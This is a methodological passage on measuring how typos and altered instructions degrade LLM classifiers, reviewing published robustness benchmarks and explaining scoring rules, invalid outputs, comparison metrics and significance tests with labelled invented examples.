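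The range can also be small, though an evaluator can only find this out by running more than one template. In the *DecodingTrust* results described earlier, GPT-4's drop on AdvGLUE differed by less than half a point between two templates.

### PromptRobust: attacks on the instruction

In the 2023 study PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues altered the instructions but not the samples. For each dataset, they wrote ten instructions that described the task and ten that gave the model a role, such as a sentiment analysis tool. They tried each instruction with and without three worked examples, which made four types of prompt, and attacked the three best performers of each type. If they ranked the prompts on the same items they later used to test the attacks, the selection effect described above would have slightly inflated the measured drops in performance.

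They used seven methods, and the table gives the average relative drop for each.

| Change to the instruction | Method | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | TextBugger | 21 percent |
| Misspelled words | DeepWordBug | 17 percent |
| Replaced words | TextFooler | 31 percent |
| Replaced words | BERT-Attack | 33 percent |
| Random string added at the end | CheckList | 12 percent |
| Irrelevant phrase added at the end | StressTest | 11 percent |
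| Instruction written in another language, then translated into English | Semantic | 22 percent |

The paper's introduction gives 39 percent as the average drop from replaced words, but the results don't support that figure. The full test covered 4,788 altered instructions.

The averages hide very large differences between models. Vicuna-13B lost 69 percent of its performance, Llama2-13B-chat 51 percent, ChatGPT 18 percent, and GPT-4 and Flan-UL2 8 percent each. GPT-4's figure is probably too favourable. Searching directly for instructions that worked against it was too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues reused the ones that had worked against ChatGPT. They found in transfer tests that such instructions often do little harm to another model.

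Some of the altered instructions were poor. For example, TextFooler changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the address" in one maths prompt. Five volunteers judged at least 85 percent of a sample acceptable, and the average drops changed little when the unacceptable ones were excluded.

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, found smaller losses on three classification tasks. They also searched for damaging changes to the instruction, but did not allow changes to the label names. Replacing words lowered accuracy by 17.4 percent of its original level and misspelling them lowered it by 7.7 percent, averaged over six instructions per dataset. Llama 3 8B lost 19.2 percent of its accuracy overall, while Flan-T5 Large, a much smaller model, lost 5.9 percent. The two studies used different models and instructions, so the smaller losses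 here don't show that newer models are more robust.

### Brittlebench: changes to the question

*Brittlebench* altered the question but left the system instruction, the fixed text that told the model how to answer, unchanged. This is closer to an input-perturbation test, though some of its changes, such as telling the model to adopt a persona, would come from a classifier's owner rather than a customer.

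The main test used six sets of multiple-choice questions and eight models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three Llama models and three Qwen3 models. It sorted the changes into four families:

- Word changes: typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and merged or split words.
- Padding: quotation marks, spaces or blank lines at both ends.
- Added text: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
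- Paraphrases written by GPT-4o.

The table gives the largest drop within each family, in percentage points, for six of the models without worked examples.

| Model | Word changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
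| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The headline loss of up to about 21 percent is the 21.61 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost when quotation marks surrounded the question. This is the worst result for the weakest model, and it did not involve typos.

The word-change column is the most relevant to a classifier, but it also needs careful reading. It shows the worst of six changes, while the other columns show the worst of three, so it would tend to be higher even if the changes were equally harmful. The typo generator also gave every word a 50 percent chance of a typo, a far higher rate than in most real messages. Milder changes did much less harm. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.19 points and Qwen3-32B's by 0.11.

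*Brittlebench* also reports that a single perturbation changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases, though even one swap between neighbours counts as a change. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, shows how far the order moved. Swapping two neighbours among six models gives 0.94. The average was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for blank lines, so typos reordered the models somewhat and blank lines reordered them a good deal. Each model answered each version only once, so some of the closer pairs might have swapped places on a second run even without a perturbation.

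### The enterprise benchmark

Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested 11 models on tasks from corporate IT support, none of which is plain classification. The models summarised cases and chats, answered questions from documents, and extracted details such as product names into a form. Depending on the category, the researchers changed the user's text, the template or both.

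| Category | Text that changed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| General | User's text: spelling, spacing, punctuation, case, wording or tone | 8.8 points |
| Format | Template: the output format it asks for | 10.3 points |
| Cross-lingual | User's text, translated, and the language requested for the answer | 12.3 points |
| Multilingual | User's text and template, both translated | 15.1 points |
| Positional | Template: the order of its parts | 18.0 points |

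These are points on a robustness score, not accuracy points. For most tasks, GPT-4.1 judged whether the content of the answer had changed and, if so, whether any rating of its quality had also changed. The score is 100 minus the percentage of items on which both changed, so a better answer lowers it as much as a worse one.

The paper's headline loss of up to 40 points comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell from 92.8 to 53.4 in the cross-lingual test. When only the user's text changed, in the general category, the loss ranged from 2.6 points for GPT-5.2 to 16.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the headline figure is a poor estimate of how much accuracy a classifier would lose because of typos.

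Every evaluator should run each model twice on identical prompts and measure all losses from that baseline, as Bogavelli and colleagues did for the benchmark. Their repeats scored 94.3 on average instead of 100, even though they set the temperature to 0 wherever the service allowed it. Without the repeats, they would have counted the 5.7 points of ordinary variation as damage from the perturbations.

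### Turning the reply into a label

Most evaluators let the model write freely and use a matching rule to extract the label from its reply. They could instead restrict what the model can write, or skip the reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the labels.

If the rule for reading labels requires an exact match, a change in how the classifier words its replies can look like a loss of accuracy. Suppose a classifier answers clean messages with one word, but sometimes answers misspelled ones with "Complaint, assuming that 'batery' means 'battery'". The label is right, but the rule rejects the reply. Here are invented counts for 500 messages.

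| Reply | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label alone | 440 | 400 |
| A wrong label alone | 50 | 52 |
| The correct label in a longer reply | 9 | 40 |
| A wrong label in a longer reply | 0 | 3 |
| No permitted label | 1 | 5 |

Under exact matching, accuracy falls 8 points, from 88.0 to 80.0 percent. Scoring the same replies with a rule that accepts any reply naming exactly one permitted label reduces the drop to 1.8 points, from 89.8 to 88.0 percent.

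Looser rules can also cause errors. Agrawal and colleagues used a grammar task with the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and a program that searched for "acceptable" would find it in both. Matching whole words fixes this, but "not acceptable" would still be counted as "acceptable". The evaluator should write the rule using replies from the separate data, then check it by reading perhaps 100 replies from each condition. If software in the real system will accept only an exact label, the test should also use exact matching, and the 8-point drop is real for that system.

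With constrained output, the software blocks every token that could not continue a permitted label, and the model chooses among the rest. Every completed reply is then a valid label, so no matching is needed. But a message too garbled to understand also gets a label, which may be little more than a guess. Constraining the output can hide confusion that free text would have revealed. Adding a label such as "unclear" lets the model avoid guessing, but it also changes the task and needs its own clean run.

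Requiring a structured format such as JSON or XML is riskier if nothing enforces it. In tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, Ministral 3 8B scored 92.0 when prompted for JSON output and 58.0 when prompted for YAML, a similar format. Gemma 3 12B never produced valid XML.

To compare label probabilities, the evaluator computes how likely the model is to write each label after the prompt and takes the most likely one. A label of several tokens has the probability

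p(label) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are its tokens. Longer labels are at a disadvantage, since every extra token multiplies the result by a number of at most 1. Suppose "complaint" is one token with a probability of 0.35, and "refund request" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The product for "refund request" is 0.30, so "complaint" wins. If the evaluator corrects for length by taking the geometric mean, "refund request" gets 0.55 and wins instead. Single-token codes such as A and B avoid the problem, though they change the template.

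Label probabilities show how close the model came to choosing a different label, which a written reply does not. But many services don't provide them, and a classifier that ranks label probabilities is a different system from one that reads written replies. For example, a model might put most of its probability on "This", the start of a sentence, and the ranking would ignore that. An evaluator should use whichever method the deployed classifier will use, on both clean and perturbed input.

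### Counting invalid outputs and refusals

An invalid output is a response from which the evaluator cannot read a permitted label. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that answered a sentiment question with "None of the above choices". Refusals, in which the model declines to process the message, and replies cut off by the length limit are each worth counting separately because they have different causes and remedies. A request that fails because the service is down is not evidence about the classifier, so the evaluator should send it again.

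A published accuracy score can largely reflect invalid outputs that the paper doesn't report. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with altered instructions on the film reviews from AdvGLUE. It scored 63.5 percent with the clean instruction and 0 percent with one altered by BERT-Attack. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50 percent, and reversing every original answer would score about 36 percent, because the mistakes would become correct. Most likely, almost none of GPT-4's replies contained a label that the scoring program could read. GPT-4 also scored 0 percent with an instruction translated into English from another language. That instruction may have been perfectly good but led GPT-4 to answer in different words.

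Vicuna's 69 percent loss has a similar weakness. With clean instructions, Vicuna averaged only 21 percent when classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so many of its replies were probably invalid before any attack.

Newer results show the same sign. In *Brittlebench*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 percent when its prompt included worked examples and quotation marks surrounded the question. Guessing at random among the four letters listed in the instruction would have been right about twice as often. The program accepted only answers inside a particular tag, so the score may be low because the model stopped using the tag. The published accuracy doesn't distinguish missing tags from wrong answers.

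Each condition therefore needs its own count of invalid outputs, and the evaluator should compute accuracy twice, with invalid outputs as errors and without them. For the 500 messages above, the results are:

| Matching rule | Invalid, clean | Invalid, with typos | Drop, invalid as errors | Drop, invalid left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact label only | 2.0 percent | 9.6 percent | 8.0 points | 1.3 points |
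| One label anywhere in the reply | 0.2 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |

Given the gap between 8.0 and 1.3 points, the team should work on the output format before working on the model's understanding of typos.

Accuracy computed without invalid outputs should never be the only figure reported. A classifier that refuses its hardest messages can score higher on the rest, so its accuracy may appear to rise under noise. The clean and noisy scores also no longer cover the same items. A third figure, computed only on items with valid outputs in both conditions, restores the pairing, but those items may still be easier than the full set.

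The most important figure depends on what a team does with an invalid output. If the message is lost or goes to the wrong desk, the invalid output counts as an error. If a person reads the message instead, the team needs to know the accuracy on valid outputs and how many extra messages its staff must read.

### Examples, labels and settings

Worked examples are part of the template, so the clean and altered runs need the same examples in the same order. If the program draws new examples for each message, it must use the same ones for both versions of that message.

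Examples in the prompt don't reliably make a classifier more robust. When Zhu and colleagues damaged the instruction, few-shot prompts held up better than zero-shot ones, but in that test the examples gave the model another way to infer the task. When *Brittlebench* put typos in the question instead, examples reduced the drop for four of the six open-weight models and increased it for two. Qwen3-32B lost 18.3 points with examples and 7.5 without.

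The names and order of the labels also need to stay the same in the clean and noisy conditions. A model may classify more accurately with the label "complaint" than with "category 3", and *Brittlebench* cites several studies in which the order of answer choices affected accuracy. Order could matter more under noise if the model tends to pick the first label when a message is hard to interpret. Comparing how often the model picks each label in the two conditions would reveal this tendency. If the first label is also the most common class, the tendency can make the classifier look robust, so at least one template should list the labels in a different order.

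The output limit must be the same in both runs and long enough for the longest useful reply. Typos can lead a model to comment on the spelling before it gives the label, so a tight limit may cut off more replies in the noisy run. Reasoning models need a higher limit, since the small one used all 20 of its tokens on reasoning.

Some providers' models reason before they answer but don't show the reasoning text, and the user can only choose how much they reason. The report should include that setting. *Brittlebench* ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and Bogavelli and colleagues ran every reasoning model at its lowest setting, so neither shows how these models perform with more reasoning.

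*Brittlebench* compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without visible step-by-step reasoning, using three kinds of word change. Reasoning corrected 3,413 of 83,870 answers and made 1,454 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.3 points in accuracy. It made the model only slightly more robust, reducing the accuracy drop caused by the word changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Temperature 0 is best for measuring the effect of typos because it removes most random variation. If the deployed classifier runs at a higher temperature, the evaluator should also test it at that temperature and repeat each item several times.

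### Prompts that mention or correct typos

A team that finds a large drop may want to add a line to the prompt such as "The message may contain spelling mistakes". This creates a different classifier, which needs its own run on the clean input. The new line could make the model "correct" an unusual product name, or add a comment about spelling to its reply, which would lead to more invalid outputs.

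Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, tested corrections on reasoning questions, mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They compared a plain prompt, a prompt that told the model to correct and answer the question in one reply, and a separate request to correct the question before it was answered. The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of maths problems.

| Errors in the question | Prompt | AQUA | GSM8K | SingleEq |
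|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or changed letters | Plain | 57.9 | 69.1 | 89.2 |
| | Correct and answer together | 53.2 | 69.1 | 83.7 |
| | Correct first, then answer | 61.0 | 73.8 | 94.7 |
| Words that sound alike | Plain | 56.3 | 66.4 | 84.1 |
| | Correct and answer together | 62.2 | 66.2 | 80.7 |
| | Correct first, then answer | 59.1 | 73.2 | 87.4 |

Doing both at once was worse than the plain prompt in four of six cases. Correcting first helped in all six but required a second request for every message. An ordinary spell-checker was less dependable, raising accuracy on two sets of questions with scrambled letters but lowering it from 89.2 to 86.4 percent on SingleEq.

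These results are encouraging for separate correction, but Mu and colleagues give clean accuracy only for the plain prompt and measure every method's drop from that figure. Their full method, which corrects the question and then adds an optimised instruction, scored 95.0 percent on the scrambled questions in MultiArith, another set of maths problems, while the plain prompt scored 90.5 percent on the clean questions. Even perfect spelling correction alone should not beat the clean score, so part of the improvement probably comes from the better instruction and would appear on clean questions too.

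Agrawal and colleagues had the model repair a damaged instruction before using it, which reduced the average relative drop by about 42 percent. They also checked accuracy with clean instructions and found that it hardly changed. A team with a fixed template can get the same benefit by proofreading it, but a team whose prompt corrects customers' messages needs to run the same check on clean messages.

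Suppose a plain prompt scores 90 percent on clean messages and 80 percent on messages with typos, while a typo-correcting prompt scores 86 and 82 percent. The correcting prompt has the smaller drop, 4 points compared with 10. But if 20 percent of real messages contain typos, the plain prompt labels 88.0 percent of all messages correctly and the correcting prompt 85.2 percent. Subtracting the correcting prompt's score on messages with typos from the plain prompt's score on clean messages would give 8 points, which is not the drop for either prompt.

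## Comparing accuracy before and after

After running the same prompt on the clean and altered versions of every message, the evaluator knows whether the classifier was right or wrong on each version. Most evaluations reduce these pairs of results to a single number, and the choice of number can determine which classifier looks best. The usual measures are all calculated from the counts of the four possible pairs.

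### One table of 500 pairs

These invented counts are for a support-desk classifier with four labels, tested on 500 messages with and without typos.

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Wrong when clean | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

Let a be the number of messages that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the perturbation (405), b the number it labels correctly only before (45), c the number it labels correctly only after (15), and d the number it labels incorrectly both times (35). The total, n, is 500.

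| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | (a + b) / n | 90 percent |
| Perturbed accuracy | (a + c) / n | 84 percent |
| Accuracy drop | (b − c) / n | 6 points |
| Relative drop | (b − c) / (a + b) | 6.7 percent |
| Attack success rate | b / (a + b) | 10 percent |
| Items with changed correctness | (b + c) / n | 12 percent |

### What each measure hides

The drop in accuracy doesn't show how many results changed, because gains cancel losses. In a test set of 500 messages, accuracy falls 6 points if 30 messages go from right to wrong and none go from wrong to right. It also falls 6 points if 80 go from right to wrong and 50 the other way. Correctness changes on 6 percent of messages in the first case and 26 percent in the second. A significance test can assess whether a net loss of 30 could be due to chance.

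The relative drop hides the starting level, since falls from 90 to 84 percent and from 15 to 14 percent are both relative drops of 6.7 percent. Zhu and colleagues introduced this measure, which they called the performance drop rate, to compare tasks and models with different clean scores. A negative value means that performance improved. Readers need to see the formula, because in *Robustness in Large Language Models* "accuracy drop" can mean either an absolute or a percentage difference.

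*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* raises two further objections to the relative drop. It is lopsided, since a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as 87.5 percent and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 as −700 percent. It is also undefined when the clean score is zero and the perturbed score is higher. Both problems matter most when an evaluator calculates the relative drop for each item and then averages the results. In the 500-pair table, the 15 gained messages would be left out of the average, making it 45/485, or 9.3 percent, instead of 6.7 percent. Calculating the relative drop once from the totals avoids this.

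The paper's alternative is Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. For an item with clean score p and average perturbed score p′, the version scaled to run from −1 to 1 is

(2 arcsin √p′ − 2 arcsin √p) / π.

With one altered version per message, this score is −1 for a lost message, 1 for a gained one and 0 for the rest. Its average is then the accuracy drop with a minus sign, and the average of its absolute values is the share of messages whose correctness changed, so both can be calculated from the four counts. With several versions per message, the score adds a little information because it gives extra weight to the first failure. For example, a message that fails on one version of three scores −0.39 instead of −0.33.

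The paper's results show that a small net change in accuracy can hide larger effects in opposite directions. On SIGA, a set of short statements that may be abusive towards a social group, Llama3-Instruct 70B's accuracy fell only from 80 to 79 percent. The average effect was −0.01, but the average absolute effect was 0.07.

The attack success rate covers only the 450 messages that the classifier got right when clean, so it leaves out the 15 gains and the 35 messages that were wrong throughout. It can't be negative, and ordinary run-to-run variation raises it. It should also be reported with its denominator. *DecodingTrust* reports that BERT-Attack's texts, made by attacking Vicuna, succeeded against GPT-3.5 100 percent of the time on one task, which would be much stronger evidence over 300 items than over three.

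None of these measures counts every changed label. A safety complaint might be labeled "refunds" on clean text and "cancellations" with typos, so the label changes but is wrong both times. If that happened to 20 of the 35 messages in d, labels would change on 80 messages, or 16 percent, while correctness changed on 12 percent. With two labels and no invalid outputs, the two percentages are always equal, because each message has only one wrong label.

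### When the measures disagree

Here the classifier above, now called A, competes with two others on the same messages.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 405 | 300 | 402 |
| Lost | 45 | 50 | 38 |
| Gained | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 35 | 125 | 60 |
| Clean accuracy | **90.0 percent** | 70.0 percent | 88.0 percent |
| Perturbed accuracy | **84.0 percent** | 65.0 percent | 80.4 percent |
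| Accuracy drop | 6.0 points | **5.0 points** | 7.6 points |
| Relative drop | **6.7 percent** | 7.1 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Attack success rate | 10.0 percent | 14.3 percent | **8.6 percent** |
| Changed correctness | 12.0 percent | 15.0 percent | **7.6 percent** |

Each classifier is the most robust by at least one measure, but A is the best one to deploy. It labels more messages correctly both with and without typos, so its overall accuracy is higher whatever share of real messages contains them. B has the smallest drop in accuracy only because it started much lower.

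Published results show the same kind of reversal. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared RoBERTa fine-tuned in the ordinary way with a version trained by FreeLB, a method meant to make models more robust. The FreeLB version scored slightly higher on AdvGLUE, 50.47 against 50.21, but its gap from the clean benchmark was also larger, 41.81 points against 41.23, because it had gained more on clean text than on altered text. Ranking the models by gap would put the FreeLB version second, even though it scored higher on both benchmarks.

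Perturbed accuracy has the opposite weakness as a measure of robustness, because a generally better model tends to score higher on everything. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) separates robustness from general accuracy with a measure called effective robustness. The evaluator uses results from many models to estimate β(x), the usual accuracy on the harder set for a model with clean accuracy x, then subtracts β(x) from the tested model's actual accuracy on that set. If classifiers with 90 percent clean accuracy usually fell to 81 percent under these typos, A's effective robustness would be 3 points. This is useful for a large benchmark, but a team with three candidates has too few results to estimate β.

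### Weak classifiers and guessing

A weak classifier can look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. On SIGA, perturbing the input lowered Granite-Instruct 13B's accuracy from 60 to 59 percent and Llama2-Chat 13B's from 81 to 78. Granite lost a third as many points, but Llama2-Chat was still 19 points more accurate on the perturbed input.

Some evaluators leave out weak models because they can learn little from changes in near-random scores. Ganesh and colleagues, for example, discuss robustness only for the 28 of their 41 models that scored above 30 percent on clean requests. This is sensible if they set the threshold before seeing the noisy results.

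Another remedy is to measure accuracy from the level of guessing, as with the XNLI scores earlier. When one class is more common than the rest, always answering with that class beats guessing at random. Suppose 60 percent of the 500 messages are questions about orders. The share of a classifier's advantage that it loses is then

accuracy drop / (clean accuracy − 60).

A loses 6/30, or 20 percent, of its advantage, and C loses 27 percent. B loses half of its advantage, even though its accuracy drop is the smallest of the three.

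A program that always gives the same answer can score higher than a language model. Of the 500 airline requests that Ganesh and colleagues took from ATIS, 74.6 percent had the label "flight". A program that always answered "flight" would therefore score 74.6 percent with or without typos, an accuracy drop of zero. The models they tested averaged 71.8 percent, even with five worked examples in the prompt.

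### Results by class

Uneven classes can also hide a serious failure. The same 500 messages might divide like this:

| Class | Right both times | Lost | Gained | Wrong both times | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions (300) | 267 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 93.0 percent | 92.0 percent |
| Refund requests (125) | 97 | 13 | 4 | 11 | 88.0 percent | 80.8 percent |
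| Cancellations (50) | 33 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 82.0 percent | 70.0 percent |
| Safety complaints (25) | 8 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 80.0 percent | 32.0 percent |

The overall drop is still 6 points, but typos make the classifier miss more than two thirds of the safety complaints. This loss is clearer when each class gets equal weight, because average accuracy then falls from 85.8 to 68.7 percent, or about 17 points. That average gives a rare class as much weight as a common one, so it can supplement the overall figure but not replace it. With only 25 safety complaints, each one changes the accuracy for that class by 4 points.

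A report should therefore print all four counts, overall and for each class, along with the accuracy of always giving the same answer, so that readers can calculate any measure they prefer. The report should also list the labels that the lost messages received. If most of the 12 lost safety complaints became order questions, the classifier may be defaulting to the most common label when the text is unclear. That would help explain why accuracy on order questions hardly drops.

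### Several altered versions of each message

Many evaluations alter each message in several ways, and there are two main ways to combine the results. In this small example, five messages each have three altered versions.

| Message | Clean | Typos | Rewording | Added link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
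| 4 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

Accuracy is 80 percent in every column, so the average over the three perturbations is also 80 percent and the accuracy drop is zero. Scoring each message by its worst result instead gives 40 percent, because only messages 1 and 5 are classified correctly under all three perturbations. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* also includes the clean version, so that the score can never exceed clean accuracy. By that rule, only message 1 counts as correct, and the score is 20 percent.

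The average estimates how often the classifier is right on altered text, if the three changes are equally common in practice. The worst case is the share of messages on which none of the tested changes causes an error. It matters more when someone can choose which change to apply. *Brittlebench* instead found the perturbation within each family that was most harmful across the whole set. That method would give 80 percent here, because each perturbation breaks a different message.

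Worst-case scores are comparable only if every classifier was tested on the same versions of each message, because adding a version can lower the score but never raise it. If each version had an independent 5 percent chance of causing an error, 86 percent of messages would be classified correctly in every version when there are three versions, and 36 percent when there are 20. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), which includes advice for the US Department of Defense, recommends reporting both average and worst-case results. It encourages worst-case testing even where deliberate manipulation is unlikely, because the tests may reveal weaknesses that don't show up in an average.

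Messages with more altered versions can dominate the average. Averaging over each message's versions first, as *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* does, gives every message the same weight.

### The ChatGPT study of February 2023

The ChatGPT study by Wang and colleagues reports one of these measures under the name of another. They tested ChatGPT on the public part of AdvGLUE and on the third and hardest round of ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models.

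Each dataset had one zero-shot prompt. The prompt for duplicate questions, for example, was a request to label two questions "equivalent" or "not_equivalent". One author ran all the ChatGPT tests. The nine comparison models ranged from 407 million to 176 billion parameters and included two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. On the sentence-pair tasks, two of the nine, DeBERTa-L and BART-L, were versions already fine-tuned for such judgements rather than prompted classifiers.

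The table gives the published attack success rates in percent, where lower is better.

| Test set | Items | ChatGPT | Best comparison model in the paper | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 148 | 39.9 | 40.5 (Flan-T5-L) | 50.0 |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 78 | 18.0 | 28.2 (text-davinci-002) | 50.0 |
| MNLI, sentence pairs | 121 | 32.2 | 44.6 (text-davinci-003) | 66.7 |
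| QNLI, questions and answers | 148 | 34.5 | 38.5 (text-davinci-003) | 50.0 |
| RTE, sentence pairs | 81 | 24.7 | 34.6 (text-davinci-003) | 50.0 |
| ANLI, sentence pairs | 1,200 | 55.3 | 57.7 (BART-L) | 66.7 |

The study also covered three tasks outside this table. On 331 product reviews, ChatGPT and DeBERTa-L tied for the best F1 score (60.6), which combines missed and false detections. On 100 medical dialogues with 50 possible diagnoses, ChatGPT scored 20.2, just ahead of text-davinci-003 at 19.6. On 30 sentences to translate from English into Chinese, text-davinci-003 did better than ChatGPT. The listed sets add up to 2,237 items, 148 more than the paper's total of 2,089, so the total probably leaves out one of the two sets with 148 items.

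ChatGPT had a clear lead on duplicate questions, MNLI and RTE. On film reviews it led by a single sentence, with 59 errors against 60. The study's code page, Microsoft's *chatgpt robust*, also lists T0, a model missing from the paper's table, with a better film-review figure of 36.5 percent. ChatGPT therefore leads on that task only if T0 is excluded.

Several of the weaker models may hardly have been classifying at all. GPT-J-6B and BLOOM have identical figures on all six sets, which would be very unlikely unless both kept choosing the same label. On duplicate questions, both have an error rate of 59.0 percent. If that came from always choosing one label, always choosing the other would have been wrong on only 41.0 percent. That would make random guessing too easy a baseline for this set, and only three of the ten models had an error rate below 41.0 percent.

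### What the published success rates measure

The paper's appendix defines the attack success rate by a formula from AdvGLUE:

ASR = Σ 1[f(A(x)) ≠ y] / 1[f(x) = y].

Here f is the model, x the clean item, A(x) its altered version and y the correct label, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. As written, the formula divides by zero for every item the model gets wrong when clean. It was probably meant to count only items the model got right before the attack, which gives b/(a + b), or 10 percent in the 500-pair table. Summing the numerator and denominator separately would instead give (b + d)/(a + b), or 17.8 percent, because it counts messages the model got wrong both before and after the attack as successful attacks. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) reprints the formula without correcting it.

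ChatGPT's published figures appear to follow neither reading. A calculation from the paper's own numbers shows that all five AdvGLUE figures equal the number of errors divided by the full size of the set:

| Test set | Errors / all items | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 59 / 148 | 39.86 percent | 39.9 |
| QQP | 14 / 78 | 17.95 percent | 18.0 |
| MNLI | 39 / 121 | 32.23 percent | 32.2 |
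| QNLI | 51 / 148 | 34.46 percent | 34.5 |
| RTE | 20 / 81 | 24.69 percent | 24.7 |

If the five figures were arbitrary, the chance of all of them fitting would be about one in 60,000. Across all ten models, 49 of the 50 AdvGLUE figures fit to within 0.1 point. The figures for random guessing equal the error rate expected by chance, which is 50 percent with two labels and 66.7 percent with three. This agrees with the calculation but is weak evidence for it, since a random guesser would have the same attack success rate under the stricter definition.

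The table therefore reports ordinary error rates, (b + d)/n, which would be 16 percent for the support desk. These rates would equal attack success rates only if ChatGPT had labelled every clean original correctly, and the paper reports no run on the originals. ANLI has no originals to run, because people wrote its items from scratch.

The mix-up probably came from borrowing a measure designed for another purpose. In AdvGLUE, f is the surrogate model under attack, and the formula is for comparing attack methods. Wang, Xu and colleagues scored the models they tested by accuracy. The ChatGPT study used the finished items and ran no attacks itself, so accuracy was the natural measure there too.

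The models can still be compared with each other, since they were all tested on the same difficult items. ChatGPT labelled 60.1 percent of the altered film reviews correctly, and none of the nine models in the paper did better. But the table doesn't show how much accuracy ChatGPT lost because of the alterations. If it would have labelled 118 of the 148 clean sentences correctly, or about 80 percent, then it could have made up to 30 of its 59 errors without the alterations. The true attack success rate would then be between 29/118 and 59/118, or 25 and 50 percent.

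An evaluator repeating the test today could fill in all four counts. On 20 March 2023, the month after the study, AdvGLUE added a version of its public set that includes the clean originals. In January 2024, it also released its previously hidden test set.

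## How sure the result is

The support-desk classifier in the 500-pair table lost 45 correct answers under typos and gained 15, an accuracy drop of 6 points. An evaluator who repeated the test would probably get a slightly different figure, for any of four reasons:

| Source of variation | What could have gone differently | Repetition needed |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The evaluator draws 500 other messages | More source messages |
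| Perturbation seed | The typos hit other letters | The same messages with several seeds |
| Prompt | A colleague writes the template | Several templates, fixed in advance, on both versions of every message |
| Identical runs | The model answers the same prompt differently | The same prompts sent again, clean and altered |

An interval calculated from one run covers three of the four sources of variation. It is based on the spread of results across messages. Each message gets its own random typos and its own reply, so chance in either adds to that spread. The template is the same for every message, so it doesn't add to the spread.

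### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks whether a drop could be due to chance, and it uses only the messages whose correctness changed. If typos made no difference on balance, each of the 60 changed messages would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like 60 tosses of a fair coin. Losses would average 30, with a standard deviation of √(60 × ½ × ½), or 3.87. The observed 45 is 15 above that average. With b losses and c gains, the distance in standard deviations is

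z = (b − (b + c)/2) / √((b + c)/4) = (b − c) / √(b + c).

McNemar's statistic is the square of z. Here it is (45 − 15)² / 60 = 15. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce a value of 15 or more about once in 10,000 tests.

The same 6-point drop is stronger evidence when it comes from 30 losses and no gains (a statistic of 30) than from 80 losses and 50 gains (a statistic of 6.9).

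When few messages change, the choice between versions of the test matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The traditional exact test was far too strict, with a false-positive rate below 3 percent in 88 percent of the scenarios. They recommend the mid-p version, whose false-positive rate never exceeded 5 percent. It adds up the coin-toss probabilities of the observed number of gains or fewer, doubles the sum and subtracts the probability of exactly the observed number. For 7 losses and 1 gain, that is 2 × 9/256 − 8/256, or 0.039. The exact test skips the subtraction and gives 0.070, which is not significant at the 5 percent level.

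### An interval for the drop

A significant result shows only that the drop is probably not zero. To get an interval, the evaluator scores each message 1 if it was lost, −1 if it was gained and 0 otherwise. The average score is the drop, 0.06. The average squared score is 60/500, or 0.12, so the variance is 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The standard error is √(0.1164/500), or 1.53 points, and the 95 percent interval is

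6 ± 1.96 × 1.53, or 3.0 to 9.0 points.

The clean and altered runs should be compared message by message, because the same messages tend to be easy or hard in both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance for this reason. A common mistake is to treat the runs as two separate samples. The standard error is then √(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.84 × 0.16/500), or 2.12 percentage points, and the interval widens to between 1.8 and 10.2 points. Here, an unpaired test would need nearly twice as many messages in each condition to be as precise as the paired test.

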